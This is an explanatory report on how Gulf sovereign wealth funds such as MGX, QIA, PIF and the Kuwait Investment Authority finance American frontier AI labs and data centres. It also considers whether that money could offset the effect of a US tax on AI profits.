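# Gulf sovereign wealth funds as financiers of American AI labs and data centres

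## The Gulf funds, the AI labs and the question about taxes

Gulf sovereign wealth funds are investment funds that belong to the oil- and gas-exporting monarchies of the Persian Gulf. State investors from Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait own shares in frontier labs, the American companies that develop the most capable AI models. These are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The investors also help pay for the data centres where the labs train and run their models. Gulf governments negotiated many of the investments alongside licences to import American AI chips.

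Gulf investment could change how an extra US tax on AI companies' profits would affect the labs. The tax might lead some private investors to put in less, which might slow the labs' expansion and the competition between them. But a Gulf government that wants a place in American AI for its own reasons could make up the difference, and the tax would then raise revenue without slowing the labs.

### Where the money comes from and who decides

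*Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026) describes a sovereign wealth fund as a vehicle that a national or regional government controls and uses to invest its surpluses for a return. A central bank also manages a country's money, but mainly to keep the currency and the financial system stable. A pension fund invests for contributors it will have to pay in the future. A sovereign wealth fund usually has no such contributors, which is largely why it can wait for returns.

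In the Gulf the surplus comes mostly from oil and gas. According to the Kuwait Investment Authority's *Santiago Principles* (2022), its self-assessment under a voluntary code for sovereign investors, all of Kuwait's state revenue enters a General Reserve Fund, from which the government pays its entire budget. A second fund, the Future Generations Fund, invests abroad, and money can be withdrawn from it only if a law allows it. The state used to transfer at least 10 per cent of its revenue to this second fund every year, but since a change of law in 2020 it does so only when the budget is in surplus. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) also receive money that their governments do not need for the budget, according to ADIA's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025) and QIA's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025).

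Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) also relies on borrowing. In its results for 2025, PIF (2026) reported its first green bond in euros and a new short-term debt programme. The Japanese bank MUFG put PIF's non-banking borrowings at $88.8 billion, up 40.5 per cent in a year. Kuwait's constitution forbids its fund to borrow in order to invest.

For decades the Gulf states kept most of their savings in bonds, especially US government bonds. Roll traces the change to the years from 2002 to 2008, when oil prices rose sharply and revenue far exceeded spending. Governments founded new funds, enlarged the old ones and began to buy companies. They wanted income that did not depend on oil, and most also wanted new industries at home.

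The surplus is less secure than it was. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, Iran attacked its Arab neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, trapping much of the Gulf's oil. Diego López, who runs the consultancy Global SWF, told Semafor in April that governments might use ADIA and the Kuwaiti fund to support their budgets. The funds have kept investing so far, though a long war would make that harder.

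Formally, the funds' boards and managers decide where the money goes. ADIA's managing director has sole responsibility for investment decisions, and both ADIA and QIA say they invest on purely economic grounds. According to their own documents, Qatar's emir appoints QIA's board and chief executive, and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs appoints ADIA's board. That chairman is Mohammed bin Zayed, ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF.

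Roll concludes that the operational independence of the Saudi, Qatari and Emirati funds is largely formal. He also concedes that direct evidence of a political motive behind any single investment is hard to find, because the funds disclose little about how they choose them. The safer conclusion is that these rulers can direct the money when they want to, though how often they do so is much harder to establish.

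### The investors

Some of the organisations in this field are funds, which own assets, and others are operating companies, which build and run them. G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia are operating companies that work in AI and the computing behind it, so they buy chips and need sites and electricity. A fund needs none of these, although its government may want them for the country.

MGX is the Gulf investor closest to the labs. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, describes an Abu Dhabi firm barely two years old, with G42 and the state fund Mubadala as founding partners and stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser. By June 2026 MGX had raised nearly $50 billion for a single fund from other sovereign funds in the region, pension funds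 and large institutions. It raises money from outsiders as a private asset manager does, and the pension funds presumably expect a market return, whatever Abu Dhabi hopes to gain.

Abu Dhabi founded Mubadala in 2002. The fund takes an active part in the companies it owns, and it set up the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers, chairs Mubadala. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs it day to day and also heads a government body that advises the president on strategy.

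ADIA dates from 1976 and is the largest fund in the Gulf. It behaves far more like a conventional investor. Just under half of its portfolio tracks market indices, and it holds almost nothing inside the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs ADIA and also heads Abu Dhabi's specialist AI investor and national security apparatus.

PIF was an obscure state fund until 2015, when the Saudi government made it the main instrument of its plan to reduce the kingdom's dependence on oil. According to Roll, about 76 per cent of its assets were inside Saudi Arabia in 2023. PIF launched Humain in 2025 to build up the country's AI capabilities. Saba and Ramadan report in *Saudi PIF assets reach $910bln in 2025* that PIF's assets that year were a preliminary $910 billion, short of its $1.09 trillion target.

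QIA, which Qatar established in 2005, is mandated to save for future generations, help diversify the local economy and steady it in a crisis. Its board has a separate committee for investments in the United States. The Kuwait Investment Authority traces its origins to 1953 and regards itself as the world's oldest sovereign wealth fund. A government minister chairs its board, and it does not seek controlling stakes in companies. Roll considers it closer than its neighbours' funds to the classic model of a fund that holds a broad portfolio and leaves strategy to others.

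The state-controlled funds of the six Gulf monarchies together managed about $5.7 trillion in June 2026, The National reported, using Global SWF's figures. The five funds described here hold roughly $4 trillion of that. The amounts below are Global SWF's for November 2026, as listed in Universal Asset Owners' *The World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Funds (2026)* (2026).

| Fund | Government | Assets (US$ billion) | Publishes its own figure? |
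|---|---|---|---|
| ADIA | Abu Dhabi | 1,128 | No |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | Kuwait | 1,002 | No |
| PIF | Saudi Arabia | 906 | Yes |
| QIA | Qatar | 580 | No |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | 385 | Yes |

Two-thirds of the money in the table is therefore an outsider's estimate. The table leaves out MGX, and adding its $50 billion would count some money twice, since part of it came from other sovereign funds. The largest Gulf fund missing from the profiles above is the Investment Corporation of Dubai, at $458 billion in the same list. Abu Dhabi also has L'imad, a fund with roughly $300 billion that absorbed ADQ, another Abu Dhabi fund, early in 2026. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026) describes L'imad's investments as concentrated in ports, railways and other local assets.

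Total assets are a poor guide to what a fund can spend on AI in a given year, because most of the money is already invested elsewhere. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) cites a forecast that Gulf funds will invest $136 billion across all industries and countries in 2026, about 2.4 per cent of their assets. Nearly half of their investment went to the United States. *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (The Star, 2026) puts 2025 investment in AI and digital technology at $12.9 billion for Mubadala, $6 billion for the Kuwaiti fund and $4 billion for QIA.

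### Why the labs need outside money

A frontier lab has to secure its computing power long before customers pay for what it produces. If a company spends $10 billion on chips and buildings, opens the site two years later and then clears $3 billion a year from it, it does not recover its outlay until the sixth year. By then it will probably have ordered several larger sites because its competitors have, and each order falls due before the previous one has paid for itself. A lab that grows this fast can run short of cash even when its products are popular.

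AI labs close the gap by selling new shares. According to Fortune's *Gulf states betting big on AI investment* (2026), Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors including MGX at the end of May 2026, and intended to use the money to expand computing capacity. The sale valued the company at $965 billion, so the new investors received about 7 per cent of it. Private investors had most recently valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

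Few investors can take part in funding rounds this large. Anthropic's round alone was bigger than the total Gulf sovereign funds invested worldwide in the first half of 2026, which Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) put at a record $53.9 billion over 108 transactions. Gulf money matters to the labs, and the Council on Foreign Relations has warned that the Iran war could reduce its flow to American technology firms. But the labs now need so much capital that even the Gulf could not easily provide it alone.

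### What a tax on AI profits might do

Investors generally have a *hurdle rate*, the lowest expected return at which they will invest. The Abu Dhabi Investment Council, a unit of Mubadala, targets a return of at least 10 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *$160 Billion Abu Dhabi Fund Eyes Bolder Bets for 10% Returns* (2026). This section uses 10 per cent as an example.

A private investor with that hurdle rate might expect 14 per cent a year from a stake in a lab. An extra tax of 20 per cent on the lab's profits would cut the expected return to 11.2 per cent, and the investor would still buy. A tax of 30 per cent would cut it to 9.8 per cent, and the investor would go elsewhere. Investors who expected lower returns would leave at lower tax rates. The tax would therefore probably drive away some investors but not all, which would leave the labs with less to spend on chips and may slow the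 race between them. People who worry that labs in a hurry will skimp on safety might count that as a benefit of the tax, besides the revenue.

Whether this investor retreats depends on what the government taxes. *Economic rent* is profit above what is needed to make an investment worth making, which here is the 4 percentage points between 10 and 14. A tax that took only a share of those 4 points would not drive this investor away. Such a tax is difficult to design, and most forms of AI profits tax would probably catch some ordinary profit too.

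A Gulf fund considering the same investment also expects only 9.8 per cent, because a tax that the lab itself pays reduces every shareholder's return. But the fund's government may also receive a *strategic benefit*, meaning whatever a state gains from an investment besides the financial return, such as easier access to American chips. The tax does not reduce this benefit. If the government values that access as highly as another 2 percentage points a year, the fund can accept any cash return above 8 per cent and will buy the shares that the private investor turned down.

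Gulf money also has a reputation as *patient capital*, meaning that its owners will wait many years for a return and do not withdraw when results disappoint. QIA, for instance, describes itself as a savings fund without pre-defined liabilities. But a patient fund can still insist on high returns. Mubadala reports its returns only over five and ten years, which suggests a long view, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets, returns and deployments in 2025* puts them at 10.7 per cent a year over five years and 10.3 per cent over ten. Patience would help a lab through a bad period, but patience alone would not bring a Gulf fund into an investment that a tax had made unattractive.

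When a tax reduces investment, the *offset* is the share of the lost investment that other investors replace. If private investors withhold $10 billion and Gulf funds supply an extra $4 billion, the offset is 40 per cent. Money that MGX would have put into Anthropic with or without the tax does not count, and neither does money spent buying shares from an existing investor, because it goes to the seller rather than the lab.

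The larger the offset from Gulf investors, the less the tax would affect the race, and an offset near 100 per cent would cancel its effect. For the offset to be large, Gulf governments would have to value their strategic benefit enough to accept a lower return, and their funds would need cash that they had not already promised elsewhere. The labs would have to be willing to sell them more shares. The US government, which controls chip exports and can block foreign investments on security grounds, would have to allow the purchases.

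## Gulf stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

MGX is the only Gulf investor known to have backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. QIA has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi state money reached xAI through Humain. The labs publish the total they raise and name the main investors, but rarely disclose how much each one invested. Most of the Gulf amounts are therefore unknown, though other investors' figures sometimes set an upper limit.

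### How a funding round works

A lab can raise cash by selling new shares. If investors value a lab at $90 billion and buy $10 billion of new shares, its *post-money valuation*, the figure that labs usually announce, is $100 billion. The new investors own 10 per cent, and existing shareholders own a slightly smaller percentage of a company with $10 billion more in cash.

One or more lead investors negotiate the price and terms and usually put in a large amount. The other investors accept those terms. Some investors pay the money they promised in instalments, or only after the lab has met a condition.

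When an investor buys existing shares, the money goes to the seller, such as an employee or an early backer, rather than to the company. One sale can combine new and existing shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing on an American stock exchange, existing shareholders planned to sell alongside the company in its listing, and Anthropic would receive nothing for their shares.

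Mubadala bought Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had acquired roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic through a 2021 investment. Institutional buyers paid a reported $884 million for FTX's shares, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the lab's funding history. FTX's court filing listed a Mubadala company, ATIC Third International Investment, as the largest buyer, at about $500 million. That money went towards repaying FTX's creditors, and Anthropic received none of it.

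The table lists the main funding rounds and share sales with a known Gulf buyer or bidder. Amounts are in billions of US dollars.

| Date | Sale | Raised | Valuation | Gulf investors and role | What they paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024 | FTX's Anthropic shares | 0.88, all to FTX | – | Mubadala, largest buyer | About 0.5 |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI round | 6.6 | 157 | MGX, participant | Not disclosed |
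| Sept 2025 | Anthropic Series F | 13 | 183 | QIA, participant | Not disclosed |
| Jan 2026 | xAI Series E | 20 | 230 | QIA and MGX, participants | Not disclosed |
| Early 2026 | xAI, before its merger | – | – | Humain | 3 |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic Series G | 30 | 380 | MGX, co-lead; QIA, participant | Not disclosed |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI round | 122 | 852 | MGX, co-lead | Not disclosed |
| May 2026 | Anthropic Series H | 65 | 965 | MGX and QIA, participants | Not disclosed |
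| June 2026 | SpaceX listing | 75 | About 1,750 | PIF and Kuwait Investment Authority, bidders | Orders of 1 to 5 each |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic listing | 81.3 | 1,270 at first close | MGX, buyer | Not disclosed |

### OpenAI

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024. *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX’s 2024 Year-End Board Meeting*, a note by the law firm Akin, describes MGX as a significant investor in that month's $6.6 billion round. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025, when the company announced a $40 billion round.

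MGX kept investing in OpenAI as the price rose. Its March 2026 investment was its fifth follow-on, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). That makes six investments in about eighteen months.

In that March round, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of committed capital and named six co-leads: SoftBank, a16z, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, TPG and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. That leaves $12 billion for all the other investors, including Abu Dhabi's MGX, which must therefore have supplied much less than the $20 billion that an equal split among the co-leads would imply.

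OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks. The total probably includes that sum, which would leave less than $9 billion for MGX, four other co-leads, Microsoft and 19 institutions that OpenAI listed as significant participants. An equal split would be about $360 million each, though MGX probably paid more as a co-lead. Even half of the remainder, $4.5 billion, would be less than 4 per cent of the round and would have bought about 0.5 per cent of OpenAI.

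Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share of the $122 billion only if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange or reaches a technological milestone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the listing in 2027. Until OpenAI lists, MGX's stake has no market price, and its value depends on the price investors agreed in the latest private deal.

Gulf sovereign funds probably supplied well under 11 per cent of the $237 billion that the three labs raised in four rounds between January and May 2026. Semafor, citing Global SWF's data, reported that the funds invested $53.9 billion in the first half of the year, a little under half of it in the United States. That American total equals about 11 per cent of the four rounds, but it includes investments outside the labs. The estimate is rough, because Global SWF may not count Humain, which is an operating company, or all the outside money that MGX manages.

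### Anthropic

QIA invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round and the two that followed, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. It seems to have been the first Gulf fund to put new money into the company. EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* calls QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer before February 2026. This omits Mubadala's purchase of Anthropic shares from FTX, perhaps because Anthropic received no money from the sale.

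In February 2026 MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round with D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund and Iconiq. EnterpriseAM treated this as MGX's entry into Anthropic, but Varghese reports that MGX already held a stake by then. An earlier purchase would probably have been much cheaper, and so more profitable for MGX, because Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026.

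MGX had a smaller role in the $65 billion round in May. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC (2026), co-led the round and published Anthropic's announcement, which lists MGX among 18 significant investors. QIA is not on that list, although Zawya reported that it took part. The round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon, so at most $50 billion was newly committed, and that came from more than two dozen investors.

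Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, valuing the company at $1.27 trillion. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) puts its value at the end of the first week at $1.6 trillion. The higher figure probably includes shares owed to employees, who held about 2.9 billion options and other share awards. Counting these would bring the value at the first day's closing price to about $1.55 trillion.

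Anthropic also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately at the time of the listing. All seven buyers were technology companies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), so none of that money came directly from a Gulf fund.

MGX bought more shares in the public sale. Gulf News, citing Bloomberg, reported that investors had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, so Anthropic could have sold the shares MGX bought to someone else, perhaps at a slightly lower price.

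An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake at the first day's close. This is the difference between what MGX paid for the shares and what they were worth at that close. MGX has not received that money, and the gain would shrink if the share price fell. For comparison, Dina values the entire stakes of Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, two of Anthropic's venture capital backers, at about $25 billion each.

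The gain alone is not enough to work out how much MGX invested, because a $20 billion gain could come from $10 billion that tripled or $5 billion that grew fivefold. MGX's spokesperson said only that buying across several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive.

MGX's outlay can still be roughly estimated by assuming that it bought all its shares in February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Anthropic's market value at the first close was about 3.3 times as high, so a gain of $20 billion would imply an outlay of about $8.5 billion. Shares that Anthropic has issued since February would raise this estimate, as would any large purchase by MGX in May, while purchases before February would lower it.

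Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus. An outlay of $8.5 billion by MGX would be about 6 per cent of that if all of it bought new shares. This would make MGX an important shareholder, but Anthropic would still have raised more than $130 billion without it.

Mowshowitz found that Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand. The company had not yet spent most of the money it had raised from investors in the Gulf and elsewhere. It will need the cash, because it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

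### xAI and SpaceX

xAI set out to raise $15 billion and ended up with $20 billion in January 2026. xAI (2026) named QIA and MGX among the investors, alongside Nvidia, Cisco and several American investment firms. It did not give individual amounts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), or separate shares from debt. Some of the $20 billion may therefore have been loans, which xAI would have to repay and which would give the lender no part of the company. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts xAI's valuation in the round at $230 billion.

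Humain's investment is an exception to the usual secrecy. The Saudi company invested $3 billion in xAI early in 2026, for a stake that would later convert into SpaceX shares, according to Kotak Neo's *Why Gulf Sovereign Funds Are Making Big Bets On SpaceX's Historic IPO*. At the January valuation, that would buy about 1.3 per cent of xAI.

SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026 and paid entirely in its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, and xAI's owners received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. SpaceX split each of its shares into five in May, so a fund that had exchanged 1,000 xAI shares then held about 716 SpaceX shares, worth roughly $97,000 at the listing price of $135.

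Investors can no longer own a stake in xAI alone, because it is now part of SpaceX. A Gulf fund that invested in xAI in January now holds shares in a company that also launches rockets and runs satellites. If the fund buys more shares from SpaceX, only part of that money will pay for AI.

Kingdom Holding, a Saudi investment company controlled by Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a billionaire member of the royal family, acquired its interest in SpaceX through a series of takeovers. The prince's position began as a $300 million stake in Twitter, according to Semafor's *Gulf’s SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026). Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X. xAI then acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI less than a year later. Each time, the prince's shares became shares of the next company. These exchanges brought xAI no new cash, but they gave a Saudi investor a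 valuable interest in it.

Kingdom Holding told the Saudi stock exchange that its SpaceX stake was worth about $6.83 billion after the first day of trading, Finance Middle East reported. PIF owns 17 per cent of Kingdom Holding, according to EnterpriseAM, so PIF's indirect interest in the SpaceX stake was worth about $1.2 billion. Private shareholders hold most of the rest, and their gains are not available to the Saudi government.

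PIF also had a direct stake of just under 1 per cent in SpaceX before the listing, according to EnterpriseAM, which adds that Saudi Arabia has no confirmed stake in Anthropic and no shares in OpenAI. Semafor calculated that 1 per cent of SpaceX would be worth about $15 billion. SpaceX's filing does not confirm any of these holdings, because each Gulf stake was too small for the company to have to report. In *Gulf Sovereign Funds Set to Back SpaceX IPO with Billions in Investment* (2026), the investment website Value the Markets estimates the combined interests of MGX, Mubadala, QIA and Oman's state fund at $15 billion to $17 billion, but that figure covers SpaceX and Musk's other ventures, not only xAI.

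SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026, raising about $75 billion at $135 a share. According to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company itself offered all of the roughly 556 million shares, so the money went to SpaceX and not to earlier shareholders.

PIF and the Kuwait Investment Authority each placed orders worth $1 billion to $5 billion, and QIA was likely to make a significant commitment, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026). If SpaceX had filled the Saudi and Kuwaiti orders completely, the two funds would have supplied between 3 and 13 per cent of the money raised. Kotak Neo pointed out before the sale that investors wanted more shares than SpaceX was selling, so the funds may well have received only part of their orders.

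### Whose money MGX invests

MGX invests outsiders' money as well as Abu Dhabi's. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), Abu Dhabi conceived the firm in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and it aims to manage more than $100 billion. MGX first planned to raise $25 billion from investors inside and outside Abu Dhabi, according to MENA Tech's *UAE Company Allocates $25 Billion to Expand Artificial Intelligence Investments*. It later increased the target for its first fund to $45 billion, and on 1 July 2026 it announced that the fund had closed at $49 billion.

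Each investor in a private investment fund commits a sum, and the manager asks for the cash when it chooses an investment. The investors own the fund in proportion to what they put in, and the manager normally takes a yearly fee and part of the profit. The $49 billion is therefore the most that MGX can call on through this fund. Some of it has already gone into 14 companies.

MGX intends the fund to invest in chips, data centres and other AI businesses as well as AI labs, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), a republished CNBC report. MGX has also backed Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data, and the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. According to the same report, AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than eight times the size of the fund.

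MGX may be able to raise more than $49 billion for its deals. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists a partnership named MGX I Co-Investment LP on its register. Managers generally use such partnerships to let their investors put extra money into a particular deal alongside the main fund, so MGX could offer a lab more in a very large funding round than its fund alone would allow.

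The fund's investors are institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). MGX did not publish what each had committed, so it is unclear how much of the fund's investment in the labs is Gulf money. It is also unclear how much of MGX's stake in each lab belongs to the fund and how much to Abu Dhabi's own investment in MGX. MGX first bought OpenAI shares almost two years before the fund closed.

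Outside investors give MGX more money but limit how it can invest, because they do not share in Abu Dhabi's strategic benefit. Reddy reported in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad that MGX promised its investors access to "differentiated and restricted opportunities", meaning deals that most of them could not join alone. If a tax made shares in the labs unattractive, MGX would have trouble justifying more purchases to these investors. Abu Dhabi could still buy shares for strategic reasons, but would probably have to use its own money.

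Some of the outside money might also have reached the labs without MGX. A large American institution can often invest in a lab directly or through an American manager. If it invests through MGX instead, the lab's announcement will list an Abu Dhabi investor, but the lab may raise no more cash than it would have otherwise. MGX adds to the total when it brings in investors who could not otherwise buy the shares, or when Abu Dhabi invests its own money that it would have spent elsewhere.

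## How Gulf money pays for data centres

Instead of buying a lab's shares, Gulf investors can support it by paying for a data centre that it rents. Owners usually combine their own money with much larger loans, so a fund can take part in a $20 billion project while investing far less. The announced size of a project is therefore a poor guide to how much Gulf money is in it, and many of the largest projects are still only planned.

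### How a data centre is financed

The developer first sets up a *project company*, a separate business that exists to own one site. This company signs the contracts for land, electricity and construction. Because it is separate, its owners can lose the money they put into the site but not their other assets.

The developer also needs a tenant, usually an AI lab or a cloud company (one that rents out computing power). The tenant signs a long lease, often before the building exists. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Developers measure data centres by the electricity they can use. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a nuclear power plant.

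The owners then put in *equity*, their own money, and the project company borrows the rest from banks or bond buyers. Lenders will lend most of the cost because the lease should provide a steady income and they have first claim on it. The owners receive only what is left after the company pays its running costs, interest and loan repayments.

With 25 per cent equity and 75 per cent debt, owners who put in $5 billion can borrow $15 billion and build a $20 billion site. Suppose the rent leaves $2.2 billion a year after running costs. A 15-year loan at 7 per cent interest would cost about $1.65 billion a year, so the owners would keep $550 million a year, an 11 per cent return on their $5 billion. After 15 years they would own the site free of debt.

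If the tenant stops paying, the project company still owes its lenders $1.65 billion a year. It may have enough reserves to cover a few months of payments while it looks for a new tenant. If the new tenant pays a quarter less, the rent will just about cover the loan payments and the owners will receive nothing. If the company can't find a tenant, the owners must put in more money or let the lenders take the site and sell it.

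Suppose the lenders sell the site early in the loan for $16 billion, 20 per cent less than it cost. They recover their $15 billion and the owners get the remaining $1 billion, losing 80 per cent of their investment. If the site sells for $15 billion or less, the owners lose everything. A good price might also be hard to get, because a slump in AI that ruined one tenant would probably reduce other companies' need for space.

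Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an AI data centre, according to estimates cited in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If the $20 billion in the example paid only for the buildings and power supply, the tenant might have to spend another $47 billion to $80 billion on equipment, which it would have to replace every three to six years.

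A cloud company often owns the chips that an AI lab uses. At a site in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory. When the cloud company also rents the building, it would normally still owe rent if the lab stopped paying. Lenders may therefore care more about Oracle's finances than OpenAI's.

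An ordinary tax on a lab's profits would not directly reduce the rent a Gulf landlord receives, because the lab owes rent whether or not it makes a profit. The tax could still reduce demand for new sites if it led shareholders to put less money into the lab. In that case, Gulf equity could finance more investment in data centres than in lab shares. If equity covered 25 per cent of the cost, $1 billion from a Gulf fund could support a $4 billion site, provided that lenders still trusted the tenant to pay.

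### Stargate

Stargate began as a joint venture to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced it at the White House in January 2025, with plans to spend $100 billion at first and $500 billion over four years. Fortune (2025) reported that MGX would be one of the initial equity investors.

OpenAI and SoftBank were each to invest $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX a combined $7 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics, which cited The Information. MGX had therefore promised less than 7 per cent of the first $100 billion. The four partners' equity came to $45 billion, and much of the rest was to be debt. SoftBank was responsible for raising it, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

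More than a year after the announcement, the Stargate joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had disagreed over their roles and the venture's structure. MGX has therefore probably paid in little, if any, of the equity it promised.

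OpenAI kept the Stargate name for sites that other companies build and finance. In September 2025, SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025) put the total planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts and the planned investment at more than $400 billion over three years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that by that December the main site, in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips and had more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. That was about 3 per cent of the planned capacity.

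Vantage Data Centers is building another Texas campus for OpenAI, called Stargate Frontier. Work there was well under way by November 2026, according to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview newsletter. A Gulf fund might own part of a developer or lend to one of its projects, but the Stargate name does not mean MGX helped pay for a site.

### Aligned and other American investments

MGX has completed a much larger deal, the $40 billion acquisition of Aligned Data Centers, through the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP). AIP's other members include Microsoft, Nvidia, the asset manager BlackRock and BlackRock's infrastructure arm, Global Infrastructure Partners. The Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's state investor Temasek also contribute money, according to CommercialSearch's *AI Consortium to Acquire Aligned Data Centers in $40B Deal*. AIP aims to invest $30 billion of equity, or up to $100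 billion including debt, so its owners would supply about 30 per cent of the full amount.

AIP's first purchase was Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas company with 51 campuses in the United States and Latin America. AIP, MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners completed the deal on 21 July 2026, according to Aligned Data Centers (2026). The deal gave Aligned an *enterprise value* of about $40 billion. That measure normally includes a company's debts as well as its shares, so the buyers probably paid less than that in cash. They did not announce how much each had contributed.

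Kuwait took part in the purchase through Wren House, the infrastructure arm of its sovereign wealth fund. The law firm Milbank advised Wren House on the deal (Milbank, 2026). The Kuwaiti fund has invested heavily in data infrastructure abroad while AI ventures in Kuwait have struggled, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

Most of the money in the Aligned deal went to the sellers, funds managed by the Australian firm Macquarie, rather than into new data centres. The sellers may reinvest it in other sites, but they are not obliged to. The buyers committed a further $5 billion at closing for Aligned's own expansion. If debt covers 70 per cent of the cost, that could support about $17 billion of construction. Aligned's 6.4 gigawatts of capacity includes planned sites as well as working ones. The frontier labs are not necessarily its main customers.

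Gulf governments have pledged far more than these deals are worth. By early 2026, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had together committed roughly $2.5 trillion to US-linked technology investments, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. At their expected 2026 pace of $136 billion a year, Gulf sovereign funds would need more than 18 years to spend that much, even if they bought nothing else. State companies and private investors could supply some of the money, but the total is better treated as a statement of intent than as planned spending.

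QIA's purchases of Anthropic and xAI shares are firmer evidence of Qatari support for the labs than Qatar's part in that total, which does not show how much QIA has spent on American data centres. Both labs can spend the money from those share sales on computing power. As part of its negotiations over chips, the UAE has also promised to invest in American data centres in proportion to what it builds at home.

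MGX also plans to build up to 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in France with the state bank Bpifrance and the AI lab Mistral, Varghese reports. Mistral, which competes with the American labs, will get priority access.

### Stargate UAE

Gulf investors are also building data centres at home, and some of these will serve American labs. The largest is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, a planned 5-gigawatt development that the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. The table shows the status of the main Gulf projects.

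| Project | Builder | Main user | Planned megawatts | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | G42 | OpenAI | 200 | Built by December 2026, now in testing |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | G42 | OpenAI | 800 | Not yet built |
| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | G42 and partners | Several companies in talks | 4,000 | Under redesign |
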